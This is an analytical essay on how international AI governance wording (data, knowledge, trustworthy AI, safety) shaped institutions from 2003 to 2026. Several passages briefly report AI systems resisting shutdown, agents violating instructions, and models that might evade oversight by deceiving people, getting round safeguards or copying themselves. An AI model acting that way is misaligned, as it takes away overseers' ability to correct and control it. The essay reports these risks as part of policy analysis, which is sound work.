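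Nearly four years passed before the slogan gave anyone a task. In 2023 the G7, again with Japan in the chair, endorsed an "Institutional Arrangement for Partnership" and placed it at the OECD. The OECD then convened an expert community, which has worked on three practical problems:

- how companies can find out which data rules apply to them
- how data rules collide with cross-border payments
- how far privacy-enhancing technologies, which let someone analyse records without seeing them, can help

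These subjects are useful, and all of them are about moving records between jurisdictions. The arrangement produces analysis and advice, but it cannot make a government change its law on data transfers. Its mandate does not cover how AI models behave.

The UN's main text on data is the *Global Digital Compact*, which states adopted in September 2024. Its headings changed a good deal before adoption, as Teleanu's comparison of the earlier stages shows.

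| Stage | Heading on data | Heading on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Protect data | Promote regulation of AI |
| Secretary-General's policy brief, 2023 | Data protection and empowerment | Agile governance of AI and other emerging technologies |
| Negotiators' issues paper, 2023 | Data protection and governance | AI |
| First full draft, 2024 | Advancing equitable international data governance | Governing emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity |
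| Adopted text, 2024 | Advance responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches | Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity |

"Protect data" suggests privacy law as the remedy, while "interoperable data governance approaches" suggests making national systems compatible so that data can pass between them. The negotiators also dropped "international" from the data heading and made "approaches" plural, which fits with letting every state keep its own system. By 2023, the word "regulation" had gone from the AI wording.

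The headings can be compared regardless of the documents' length. Knowledge is named in one of the eleven WSIS action lines and none of the Compact's five objectives, while data is named in one objective and no action line. But Kurbalija's "no knowledge" goes too far. In the May 2024 draft that Teleanu summarised, governments promised to share knowledge and to pool what they knew about digital entrepreneurship, so the draft still included knowledge as a form of technical assistance.

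### The UN working group on data

In the Compact's provisions on "data", states asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that also reviews progress on the WSIS goals, to create a working group on data governance. The group is to discuss the subject "at all levels as relevant for development" and recommend ways forward, which may include common principles, proposals for interoperability and options for sharing the benefits of data.

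The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data welcomed this as a concrete process, because no globally recognised framework for data governance existed. Steve McFeely, the OECD's chief statistician, argued at a meeting covered in Digital Watch's *Data first in the AI era* (2025) that national rules are not enough when most data ends up in cloud systems that the country doesn't control. A writer for Bot Populi, commenting while the text was still under negotiation, complained that its drafters treated interoperability as a "magic bullet".

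The working group started in spring 2025 and asked for views. Bovarini and colleagues counted the words in the 67 submissions on fundamental principles and the 64 on interoperability. "Privacy" and "sharing" are among the 20 most common words in both sets. "Knowledge" is in neither top 20, though this may only be because the question was about data. The contributors agreed on a long list of values but disagreed on whether data should move freely across borders or stay within them, more or less as the G20 had in 2019.

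DENIC gives 2027 as the deadline for the final report, so as of early December 2026 the group's main product is the consultation. That is a thin result, but it would be unfair to compare it with the privacy authorities, which had statutory backing from the start.

### What a data rule does not reach

A rule about data applies when someone collects, stores, transfers or deletes it. If a company trains a model on lawfully obtained text that identifies nobody, and keeps that text on servers in the right country, it has met most of what a data regulator can require. The model may still deceive a user, help with a cyberattack or continue after being told to stop. These problems come from what the model learned to do, and usually appear only when someone runs it.

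Officials can extend the data frame to some AI risks. Bias from unrepresentative records is clearly a data problem, and the GDPR gives people some rights against fully automated decisions. Some contributors to the UN working group wanted developers to track where their data came from and to answer for the collective harms of their algorithms. The frame seems to work when officials can trace a harm to records about people, but it fails for loss of control, where there may be no such records.

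The Compact's data chapter also offers little on who owns the knowledge that goes into a model. Privacy law protects personal data. A novel or a chemistry textbook isn't personal data, so disputes over training on them go to copyright courts, and material in the public domain has no owner who could sue. In the 2003 Declaration, however, governments wrote that information in the public domain should be easily accessible and "protected from misappropriation". They cannot have had AI training in mind, but a delegate looking for agreed language on who may profit from humanity's shared writing would find more to use there than in the Compact's data chapter.

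### The case for putting knowledge back

Kurbalija sorts the risks of AI by time. The immediate risks are to schools, publishing and jobs. The medium-term risk is the "huge concentration of our knowledge in the hands of few companies", and he stressed that he meant knowledge, not data. The long-term risk is that AI might destroy us, which he thinks people should discuss calmly, with the kind of tools they use for climate change.

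The argument behind his middle risk is roughly that even perfect rules for records would not reduce the power a company gains from running a language model. A regulator can order a database's owner to correct or delete a record, but a language model holds very few records in that sense. Training has turned a vast amount of text into an ability to answer questions, and the company that runs the model can influence which answers people get.

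This seems right, but the word "knowledge" doesn't by itself raise the problem of concentration. In 2003 governments used it to mean access, so a company that gives everyone a free chatbot could claim to be carrying out the Geneva programme. To cover concentration, governments would have to use the word in a new sense, and then they might as well write "concentration" or "market power". "Knowledge" is also harder to turn into a rule than "data". An inspector can check whether a file has crossed a border, but it is hard to see how she would check whether knowledge has become too concentrated.

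Changing the word to "knowledge" would also not help with models that resist correction. Kurbalija dismisses the alarm at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where he felt the discussion had become irrational. Framing the issue around knowledge, as he means it, would move attention towards education and corporate power, and loss of control would probably get about as much attention as before.

The 20-year review of the summit, known as WSIS+20, gave supporters of "knowledge" a chance to try. After the first draft appeared in August 2025, UNESCO proposed changing "Information Society" to "Information and Knowledge Societies". The World Summit Awards, a civil society network that grew out of the original summit, called the absence of "knowledge society" a "fatal flaw". CADE's *World Summit Awards warns WSIS+20 risks ‘Failing the Vision’* reports that the network wanted governments to focus on skills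 and human reasoning, and to confront the power of a few technology companies directly.

UNESCO's edits are a reminder that institutions choose words as well as the other way round. UNESCO leads the work on access to knowledge, so a larger place for the word in the text would mean a larger place for UNESCO in the follow-up. (Mansell (2013) had asked at the ten-year review whether new talk of knowledge societies would change UNESCO's own priorities and practices, which is the harder thing to bring about.)

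The Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, after governments had objected to 55 of its 127 paragraphs. The disputed topics DENIC lists include development goals, gender, climate, human rights, sanctions, and above all money and the role of governments in running the internet. "Knowledge" isn't on the list. On data and AI, the negotiators mostly repeated what states had decided elsewhere. DENIC still describes the goal as an "information society", the phrase used in 2003.

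DENIC counted references to another of the review's terms, "stakeholders", and to the "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which companies, experts and civil society take part along with governments. There were 22 in the 122 paragraphs of the Tunis text of 2005, 19 in the 71 paragraphs of the ten-year review, and 51 in the 127 paragraphs of the new one. The rate per paragraph has more than doubled since Tunis. Yet during the negotiations over the new text, governments kept everyone else out of the final talks and didn't even admit the official advisory group as a silent observer.

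### "Knowledge" as evidence for governments

By then governments were funding knowledge about AI in a different sense, scientific evidence that officials can use. At Bletchley Park in November 2023 they agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most capable AI. It became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is in the UK AI Security Institute, and the report's contributors include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

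The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the second body of this kind. In its August 2025 resolution, the Assembly tasked the panel with issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
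|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at an invitation-only summit | General Assembly, all 193 states |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Led by | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Staff support | UK AI Security Institute | UN Secretariat, within existing resources |

If a mandate's wording decided what a body looks at, the UN panel would probably have said less about dangerous model behaviour than the report with "safety" in its name, because the panel has a much wider field to cover. Its working areas include health and agriculture, the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety, according to beSpacific (2026), a research blog that reposted the UN's announcement.

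The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. On the title page of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised an "evidence-based assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts", almost word for word the Assembly's phrase. But the press release from the United Nations (2026) already warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw led with the problem of controlling AI, quoting the panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reporting its finding that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Business Standard ran a Reuters story with the same emphasis, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

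Some of this is journalists picking out the frightening part of a long document. But the panel covered loss of control prominently enough for them to find it, even though its mandate doesn't use the term. One explanation is that the word "risks" was broad enough to include it. Another is that Bengio, who has warned about this danger for years, now leads both reports. A third is that by 2026 other people had run the shutdown tests that the panel cannot run itself. None of these requires the exact wording to have mattered much, as long as it didn't exclude the subject.

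The co-chairs spoke more freely in interviews. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio complained that governments lack the right national and international tools, and Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, said that "the cost of waiting is rising". Those remarks come close to telling governments what to do. The rule that the panel must be "non-prescriptive" applies to its report, and the Assembly has little control over what the co-chairs say to the press.

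The panel had also announced "thematic briefs" on fast-moving issues, besides its yearly report. In September 2026 it published one on misaligned AI agents, systems that act on their own and pursue aims their users did not intend. That subject is far from "data". The panel chose it freely, since the Assembly had named no particular risk to start with. An incident involving AI agents in July may have influenced the choice at least as much as that freedom did.

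### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel's report was meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The resolution's wording is easier to trace in the Dialogue's proposed themes, which the United Nations page lists with the numbers of the clauses they come from. For example, the theme on closing AI divides combines clause 4(b), on building capacity in developing countries, with clause 4(g), on open-source software, open data and open models. The organisers had consulted governments and outside groups for months, but they took the outline of the themes from the clauses.

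The meeting had four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and human rights. Loss of control had to fit under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Developing countries had good reason to want the theme on AI divides. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that these countries feared falling behind permanently, with the leading developers concentrated in two countries.

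The Dialogue met at the same time and in the same venue as the annual WSIS forum, which uses the older vocabulary. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, thought the AI diplomats could learn from WSIS. They credit it with bringing in poorer countries by tying technology to development, and with not trying to centralise rule-making. They also note the standard criticism that its two decades of dialogue produced few tangible outcomes and no real means of holding anyone to account.

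The first Dialogue has not yet escaped that criticism. It ended without a negotiated text, and on 8 September the co-chairs issued an 18-page summary instead. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the summary showed the clearest agreement on protecting children from AI-related harms. That risk is real and easy to agree on. It is also quite different from the warning that made headlines five days before the meeting opened, which suggests that giving governments evidence does not determine which part of it they will take up.

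The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the panel's first comprehensive report will be up for discussion. The scientists have now brought agents that disobey instructions to the UN's attention, but states have not yet given any UN body the job of dealing with them.

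## What did "trustworthy AI" lead governments to build?

In 2019, while the G20 was taking up the slogan "data free flow with trust", two expert groups each wrote a short list of the qualities that a "trustworthy" AI system should have. The European Commission had appointed one of them, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the OECD had convened the other. Each had more than 50 members. Governments have since used the lists in an observatory, national strategies and an EU law that imposes fines.

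### An aim that came before the principles

The EU group was open about why it wanted trust. In the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018), the experts wrote that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". They also promised not to stifle innovation. After more than 500 comments they presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with seven requirements for an AI system:

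- people can oversee it and make informed decisions about it
- it is safe and robust, with a plan for when something goes wrong
- it protects privacy and handles data properly
- it is transparent, so that users know they are dealing with an AI
- it is fair, and a wide range of people can use it
- it benefits society and spares the environment
- someone is accountable for what it does

The OECD set the purpose of its AI Principles before the experts began writing them. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to develop principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption, and the group first met that September. Governments then adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the principles. In the preamble they called trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and spoke of making it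 a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

### Turning a harm into a property

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks women down. A union might call this discrimination by the employer. In the language of "trustworthy AI", the software lacks fairness. Experts can put fairness on a list, engineers can test for it, and somebody can certify the result, much as they would with a lift.

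The EU moved in steps from questions for developers to legal duties. In 2019 the expert group attached questions to each of its requirements, such as fairness, so that developers could check whether they met them. Companies and others tried out the questions between June and December of that year, and in July 2020 the experts turned them into a web-based checklist that developers fill in about their own systems. The AI Act of 2024 then required providers of high-risk systems (the companies that put them on the market) to look for biases and correct them.

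Checking a system against a list works for harms that an engineer can find by examining that system, but it can miss others. Hiring software can pass every item on the list and still put recruiters out of work, and nobody can tell from a single model how much electricity the whole industry uses. The EU's experts did list environmental well-being. But when Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, compared four EU documents from 2019 and 2020 with the AI Act and three texts on applying it, they found less attention to the environment and the future of work in the later group.

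### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD revised its text in two steps, the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the rest in May 2024.

| Subject | 2019 | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system pursues | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Heading of the second principle | Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
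| Role of people | "capacity for human determination" | "human agency and oversight", also against misuse |
| Stopping a system | Not mentioned | People can override, repair or decommission it |
| Plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision | For anyone who wants to challenge the decision | "Where feasible and useful" |
| Traceability and risk management | Under robustness, security and safety | Under accountability |
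| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Also human rights, labour and intellectual property |
| False information | Not mentioned | Under both rights and safety |
| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" |

The OECD describes several of these edits as clarifications, which is fair for most of them, but the one about explanations looks more like a weakening of the principle. People harmed by a system should still get information that lets them challenge its output, but developers are no longer expected to explain the logic to them in plain terms in every case.

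Two of the changes bear on loss of control. Replacing "human-defined objectives" with wording that includes "implicit" ones makes it easier to cover a model that picks up an aim in training that nobody chose. The new clause on stopping a system goes further. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override an AI system or shut it down safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The language of trustworthy AI could therefore cover loss of control, at least once chatbots had made the problem easier to imagine.

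The instructions at the end of the text hardly changed, however. In 2019 governments told the digital policy committee to continue its work, develop guidance, provide a forum and report back, and in 2024 they told it to do the same four things. Nobody received the job of finding out whether a given system can in fact be overridden. The later reports may even come less often. The 2019 text required them "regularly" after the first one, and now the limit is ten years. Here a risk entered an international text without any new mandate. (Some governments had already given the testing of advanced models to new safety institutes by then, which may be why nobody thought of asking the OECD.)

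### What the OECD and its imitators built

The instruction to provide a forum led the OECD to open the AI Policy Observatory, an online database of national AI policies, in February 2020, together with a network of experts. The OECD added a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022 and also runs a monitor that collects press reports of incidents involving AI. This work counts as a mandate because it has staff and a duty to report to the OECD Council.

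It is harder to credit the phrase "trustworthy AI" for the OECD's observatory and database. In the notes to the 2019 text, the OECD announced that the observatory would launch at the end of that year. The committee that drafted the principles was also planning the database, and it would probably have built one even if the principles had used a different adjective.

In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) concluded that governments were implementing the principles. By then, 41 of the 46 countries that had adhered to them had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. The observatory held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. These figures come from government officials, whom the OECD invites twice a year to report their own policies. The ten principles also include investing in research and training workers, so almost any AI strategy would probably match some of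 them. The review names four governments (Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye) as having drawn on the principles in their strategies, which is better evidence of influence than the totals.

According to the same review, the EU's lawmakers and the drafters of the Council of Europe convention both adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. In the EU, that definition now helps determine which software a binding law covers. Few people outside the drafting process debated this technical definition, but it is probably the clearest case of soft-law wording on AI having legal consequences.

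In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This extended the principles to China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered to the OECD's own text by the end of 2023. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat to follow up on them.

Canada and France took another route, proposing an International Panel on AI in 2018. In 2020 the Global Partnership on AI opened with 15 founding members, who pledged to respect the OECD principles. Sengupta describes its purpose as closing the gap between AI research and its use, through research and applied projects. That is much closer to promoting adoption than to the assessment of dangers that the word "panel" suggests. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work and kept its name.

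### UNESCO's different word

UNESCO's members chose the word "ethics" for the Recommendation that 193 states adopted in November 2021. It also lists transparency and fairness, but it focuses on human rights and dignity and has separate chapters on subjects such as gender equality, the environment and education.

For their later study of international bodies, Golpayegani and colleagues hand-coded the UNESCO, OECD and G20 texts. The main codes included human rights, environmental protection and gender equality for UNESCO; privacy, employment and risk for the OECD; and innovation and the economy for the G20. The OECD, G20 and UN documents covered largely the same topics, while the UNESCO and Council of Europe documents differed, with more on vulnerable groups.

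The difference seems to have carried over into at least one set of institutions. Latin American and Caribbean ministers based their 2023 Santiago Declaration on the UNESCO text, and the declaration led to an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. Sengupta lists five priorities in the region's roadmap for 2024 and 2025, including the environment and the protection of vulnerable groups. The word "trustworthy" tends to draw attention away from both subjects. Still, UNESCO is an agency for education and culture, and governments that wanted its help would have heard about these subjects whatever the Recommendation was called.

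### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the largest thing governments have built on "trustworthy AI". Its purpose, according to *Article 1*, is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. *Recital 27*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, recalls the expert group's seven principles and calls them "non-binding", but the Act makes many of their ideas binding for high-risk systems.

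A provider must show that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. How it does so depends on the system:

- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider carries out the check itself. SpringLex, an online copy of the Act, has the clause, under which no outside body takes part. In the annex on this procedure, which the software firm INNOQ reproduces as INNOQ's *Annex VI*, the provider declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies.
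- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that the provider may choose between its own check and an outside one by a notified body. The choice depends on its having applied the official technical standards.
- For AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, the procedure follows the existing rules for the product.

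The standards were the difficult part. An expert group can quickly put "fairness" on a list, but an engineer needs to know which test to run and what result is good enough. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers admitted that the standards were late and that some national authorities did not yet exist. They delayed the main duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. They also loosened a duty on training, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

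In the same regulation, they banned apps that generate intimate images of people without consent. They did so in response to a harm that had become widespread, rather than adding a property to the list.

EU lawmakers would probably have written a law about placing AI systems on the market even if they had started from "ethics" or "safety" instead of "trustworthy", because that is the kind of law they have the power to pass. The EU can harmonise rules for goods in its single market, and it cites that power as the basis of the 2026 regulation. It had already been checking products this way for decades. The word "trustworthy" suited this existing system very well, which may be part of why officials liked it.

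The EU AI Act requires a company that sells a hiring tool to state the tool's intended purpose. A language model has thousands of purposes, so the Act contains separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these rules, and a code of practice accompanies them. The code's chapter on the most serious risks is titled "safety and security", without the word "trustworthy".

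### Where "accountability" went

The word "accountability" became less common in EU texts as compliance language grew, though this may only reflect the move from guidelines to a statute. Golpayegani and colleagues add that language about "value chains" (who supplies what to whom) also replaced it. Whether the change matters depends on what "accountability" had covered.

In the 2019 guidelines, accountability meant responsibility for outcomes, systems that auditors can examine, and redress for people who suffer harm. Lawmakers turned auditing into documentation duties and made responsibility more specific by giving separate duties to those who sell a system and those who use it. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability to make it easier for injured people to claim damages, but withdrew it in 2025. Companies in the EU now answer mainly to regulators, and the people their systems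 harm have gained less. Golpayegani and colleagues also see gaps for suppliers of data and developers of underlying models.

The OECD's accountability principle grew from one sentence in 2019 to three paragraphs in 2024. The OECD used the word "trustworthy" throughout, so the word does not seem to have prevented more detailed text on accountability.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

In 2023, governments began using "trustworthy" alongside "safe" and "secure". That July, leading American AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House under the headings of safety, security and trust. The G7, chaired by Japan, was then running the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks prompted by the release of ChatGPT. In October it produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Ben Buchanan,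 a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the code was "built heavily upon" the companies' promises. The code and President Biden's executive order, both issued that month, used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The following March, American diplomats took the phrase to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states accepted a resolution that used it.

The tasks under the formula differed a great deal:

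| Text | What the formula covered | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Tests for biological threats and self-replicating models, cybersecurity, intellectual property | Companies, voluntarily |
| US executive order (October 2023) | Policies and technical tools for AI | Federal agencies, on the president's orders |
| UN resolution (March 2024) | AI for sustainable development, outside the military | Member states, by recommendation |

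A company that followed the code would check whether its model can copy itself, which is directly relevant to loss of control, but the UN resolution did not require governments to consider this. More states accepted the three adjectives as the duties attached to them became lighter, so the adjectives alone are a poor guide to which risks anyone will examine. Even scholars use them loosely. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) recounts the same sequence with the adjectives in reverse order.

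The Biden administration contributed to all three texts, so American influence explains the phrase's spread up to March 2024 just as well as copying does. Later events are better evidence for copying. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, yet the phrase still headed the list of topics for the UN's Global Dialogue that August.

The G7 also has a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, operated by the OECD, where developers of advanced AI can publish descriptions of how they manage risk and govern their work. Reporting is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part. A long list of participants would show that companies are willing to write reports, but not that they run the tests, and the framework has no inspectors to check.

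### Who fills in the form

Critics say that "trustworthy" serves the people who want AI adopted, and the drafters said much the same. This need not be a fault, since crash tests help to sell cars and also benefit the people who buy them. It becomes a problem when trust and safety call for different things. Advertising can make people more confident in a product without changing it, and an honest warning may make them less confident. Since 2019 the OECD's committee has had instructions to promote "trust in and adoption of AI". An official there who found that people already trust chatbots too much would have to look elsewhere in the text for support for acting on this.

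The second criticism is that the word "trustworthy" blurs who is responsible. This is true of the OECD text, which says that "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe" without specifying who must make them so. It says "AI actors" should be accountable according to their roles, but the term covers everyone who deploys or operates a system, so a developer and its customer can each blame the other. The criticism applies much less to the AI Act, which gives providers and deployers separate lists of duties.

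Defenders reply that "trustworthy AI" gave governments their first shared list of qualities that people could check for in AI systems. The list is more widely shared than any rival from the same years, although versions differ. For example, the version from NIST, the US standards agency, includes explainability and resilience but not the EU's environmental requirement.

Those being checked nearly always provide the answers themselves. Governments report their own policies to the OECD, developers fill in the EU's checklist about their own systems, and companies write their own Hiroshima reports. Most providers of high-risk systems will also sign their own declarations under the AI Act, but the Act, unlike the other schemes, lets authorities act on the answers. National authorities will be able to ask for the documents behind a declaration, and the AI Office can inspect premises and impose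 fines for the systems it supervises. The first declarations for hiring software are due in December 2027, nine years after the expert group published its draft.

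## How did "safety" rise, vanish and return between 2023 and 2026?

In November 2023, the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was about safety alone. Days earlier, the Hiroshima code and President Biden's executive order had used "safe" alongside "secure" and "trustworthy". The summit was the first in a series that changed its name with nearly every host. Later summits were held in Seoul, then in Paris as the AI Action Summit and in New Delhi as the AI Impact Summit. In November 2026, the UN and Barbados brought "safety" back with a Special Summit on AI Safety.

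Governments sometimes kept writing "safety" in their declarations after they had stopped describing any danger, and the word did not always cover the same dangers. The pattern in the declarations is therefore less simple than the fall and return suggested by the titles.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. The declaration said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. It attributed those risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want it to pursue. It warned that the result could be "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

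The Bletchley Declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and deceptive content, but its agenda for further work covered only frontier risks. "Safety" in the declaration therefore included accidents, loss of control and attacks by people using AI. Later texts often put such attacks under "security".

South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, making safety one of three goals. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes Seoul as the point where the discussion moved beyond the frontier laboratories to how countries use AI across the economy.

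That fits the leaders' text better than the statement their ministers signed the next day. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described loss of control more concretely than anyone had at Bletchley, citing models that might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to set its own limits on how much risk it would tolerate.

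### Paris, February 2025

France invited a much larger group to its AI Action Summit, and 58 states signed the closing statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories set six priorities, starting with access to AI for countries that lack it (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They also wanted to avoid market concentration, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and recognised a need for other observatories to track its effects on jobs.

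The 2025 Paris summit statement uses the word "safety" four times. Two uses refer to the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, which the signatories commended. The third is in a long list of topics for "global reflection", just before sustainable development. The fourth is in a sentence saying that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Internet platforms use that phrase for the departments that deal with abusive content, and the drafters may have meant something similar, because the only risks they went on to name were those to "information integrity". The statement does not mention misuse of frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

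China, India, Japan and every EU member signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to CEPA, the two countries feared slowing innovation and thought the statement did too little on security. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech. The complaint about security came mainly from London, so the British refusal was partly a protest that the text said too little about risk.

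### The G7 comes full circle

Four months later, G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which, as Kraus pointed out, does not contain the word "safety".

Kraus sees the statement as a return to the G7's earlier position. François Mitterrand raised artificial intelligence in a 1982 address, but G7 documents did not mention it again until 2016, when members recognised the importance of research on AI and robotics. In 2017 their ministers foresaw "immense benefits". At Charlevoix in 2018, leaders adopted a Common Vision for AI that presented it as a help with pressing global problems. They included safety in a list of matters for industry to deal with: "accountability, assurance, liability, security, safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse". In 2019 they wrote that AI might have "disparate effects" on the economy and on privacy. The 2021 and 2022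 summits added little beyond support for the Global Partnership on AI.

The Hiroshima process of 2023 then shifted the emphasis to risks, and in 2024 G7 governments still discussed risks alongside benefits. Leaders in Apulia heard Pope Francis call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and ministers repeatedly raised risks in a plan for adopting AI at work.

In the 2025 statement, the leaders used the word "risks" for "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", mostly meaning the danger of missing out on AI. Their remedy was more adoption. Their other worry was the strain on power grids. They offered small firms a road map to "move from uncertainty to opportunity", but did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

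### New Delhi, February 2026

The governments at New Delhi dropped "risk" as well. CEPA found neither "risk" nor "safety" in their declaration, which says only that "potential security aspects remain important" before discussing voluntary measures and shared guidance.

The news agency AFP summed up the declaration as "secure, trustworthy and robust" (*Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, The Daily Tribune, Bahrain). The General Assembly's 2024 phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy", so the new formula has "robust" in place of "safe". A robust system keeps working under strain, which is good if it is working on the right task, but the word is less helpful when a system competently does something nobody wanted.

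The New Delhi text had more signatories than any other summit's. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP story in Dawn, counted 86 countries, including the United States and China, and reported that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. CEPA later put the number at about 91, including Britain, Russia and the EU; presumably some governments joined after the summit closed. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, both signed in New Delhi. In CEPA's view, the drafters won this wide support by setting no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability.

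The harm the signatories had in mind was unequal access. They wrote that "AI's promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

### A broader agenda or a retreat?

Some people in international digital policy had wanted a change of subject, including Jovan Kurbalija of Diplo, who had complained about the alarm at Bletchley. On this view, the Paris statement was an improvement because more countries took part, and they discussed effects that people were already feeling, along with market concentration, which Bletchley's signatories had ignored. Poorer countries in particular had little reason to attend meetings about models they did not have.

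Some evidence suggests that they had been left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 had never joined any discussion on AI before.

Kraus calls the same change a retreat. Besides the G7 and the Paris summit, he cites the Munich Security Conference. Companies signed a pledge there in 2024 to protect elections from AI, and nobody tried to replace it when it expired. NATO adopted a plan that accepted some extra risk in exchange for faster procurement. Kraus does not think the work stopped altogether, since safety institutes were still testing models together and the International AI Safety Report continued. But he warns that if leaders do nothing, they may later find themselves "scrambling to act under intense time pressure".

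The two readings differ mainly over whether one subject had to make way for the other. The Seoul declaration suggests it did not, since its title includes safety, innovation and inclusion, and ministers at the same summit gave their most detailed account of loss of control. Declarations also have no fixed length, so the Paris statement, at about 800 words, could easily have included another sentence on misuse.

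If governments were turning from speculative dangers to everyday ones, their texts should mention the everyday ones. The Paris text does mention jobs, energy and inequality, at least as topics to study. The G7 statement from Alberta mostly leaves everyday harms out, even one as common as deepfake fraud. The broader-agenda reading therefore fits the Paris text fairly well and the Alberta statement badly.

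New Delhi is a mixed case. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises the view of Marília Maciel, a Diplo analyst who wanted inclusion on the agenda. She credited India with broadening the debate to development and access, but was disappointed with what the declaration did for inclusion. She thought the host had pushed many of its own priorities into working groups and voluntary initiatives, and that the cautious phrasing was a retreat from even modest collective ambition.

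### Evian and the Call for Control

The change back was quick. The G7 held a meeting on AI at its June 2026 summit in Evian, and governments later listed it as groundwork for their November declaration but did not quote from it. The meeting did not bring together the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The think tank Brookings titled its July briefing on that season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

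In Geneva in July, Guterres named four priorities for AI, with safety at the top. He argued that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share an approach to testing, risk measurement and liability, according to the UN transcript. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017.

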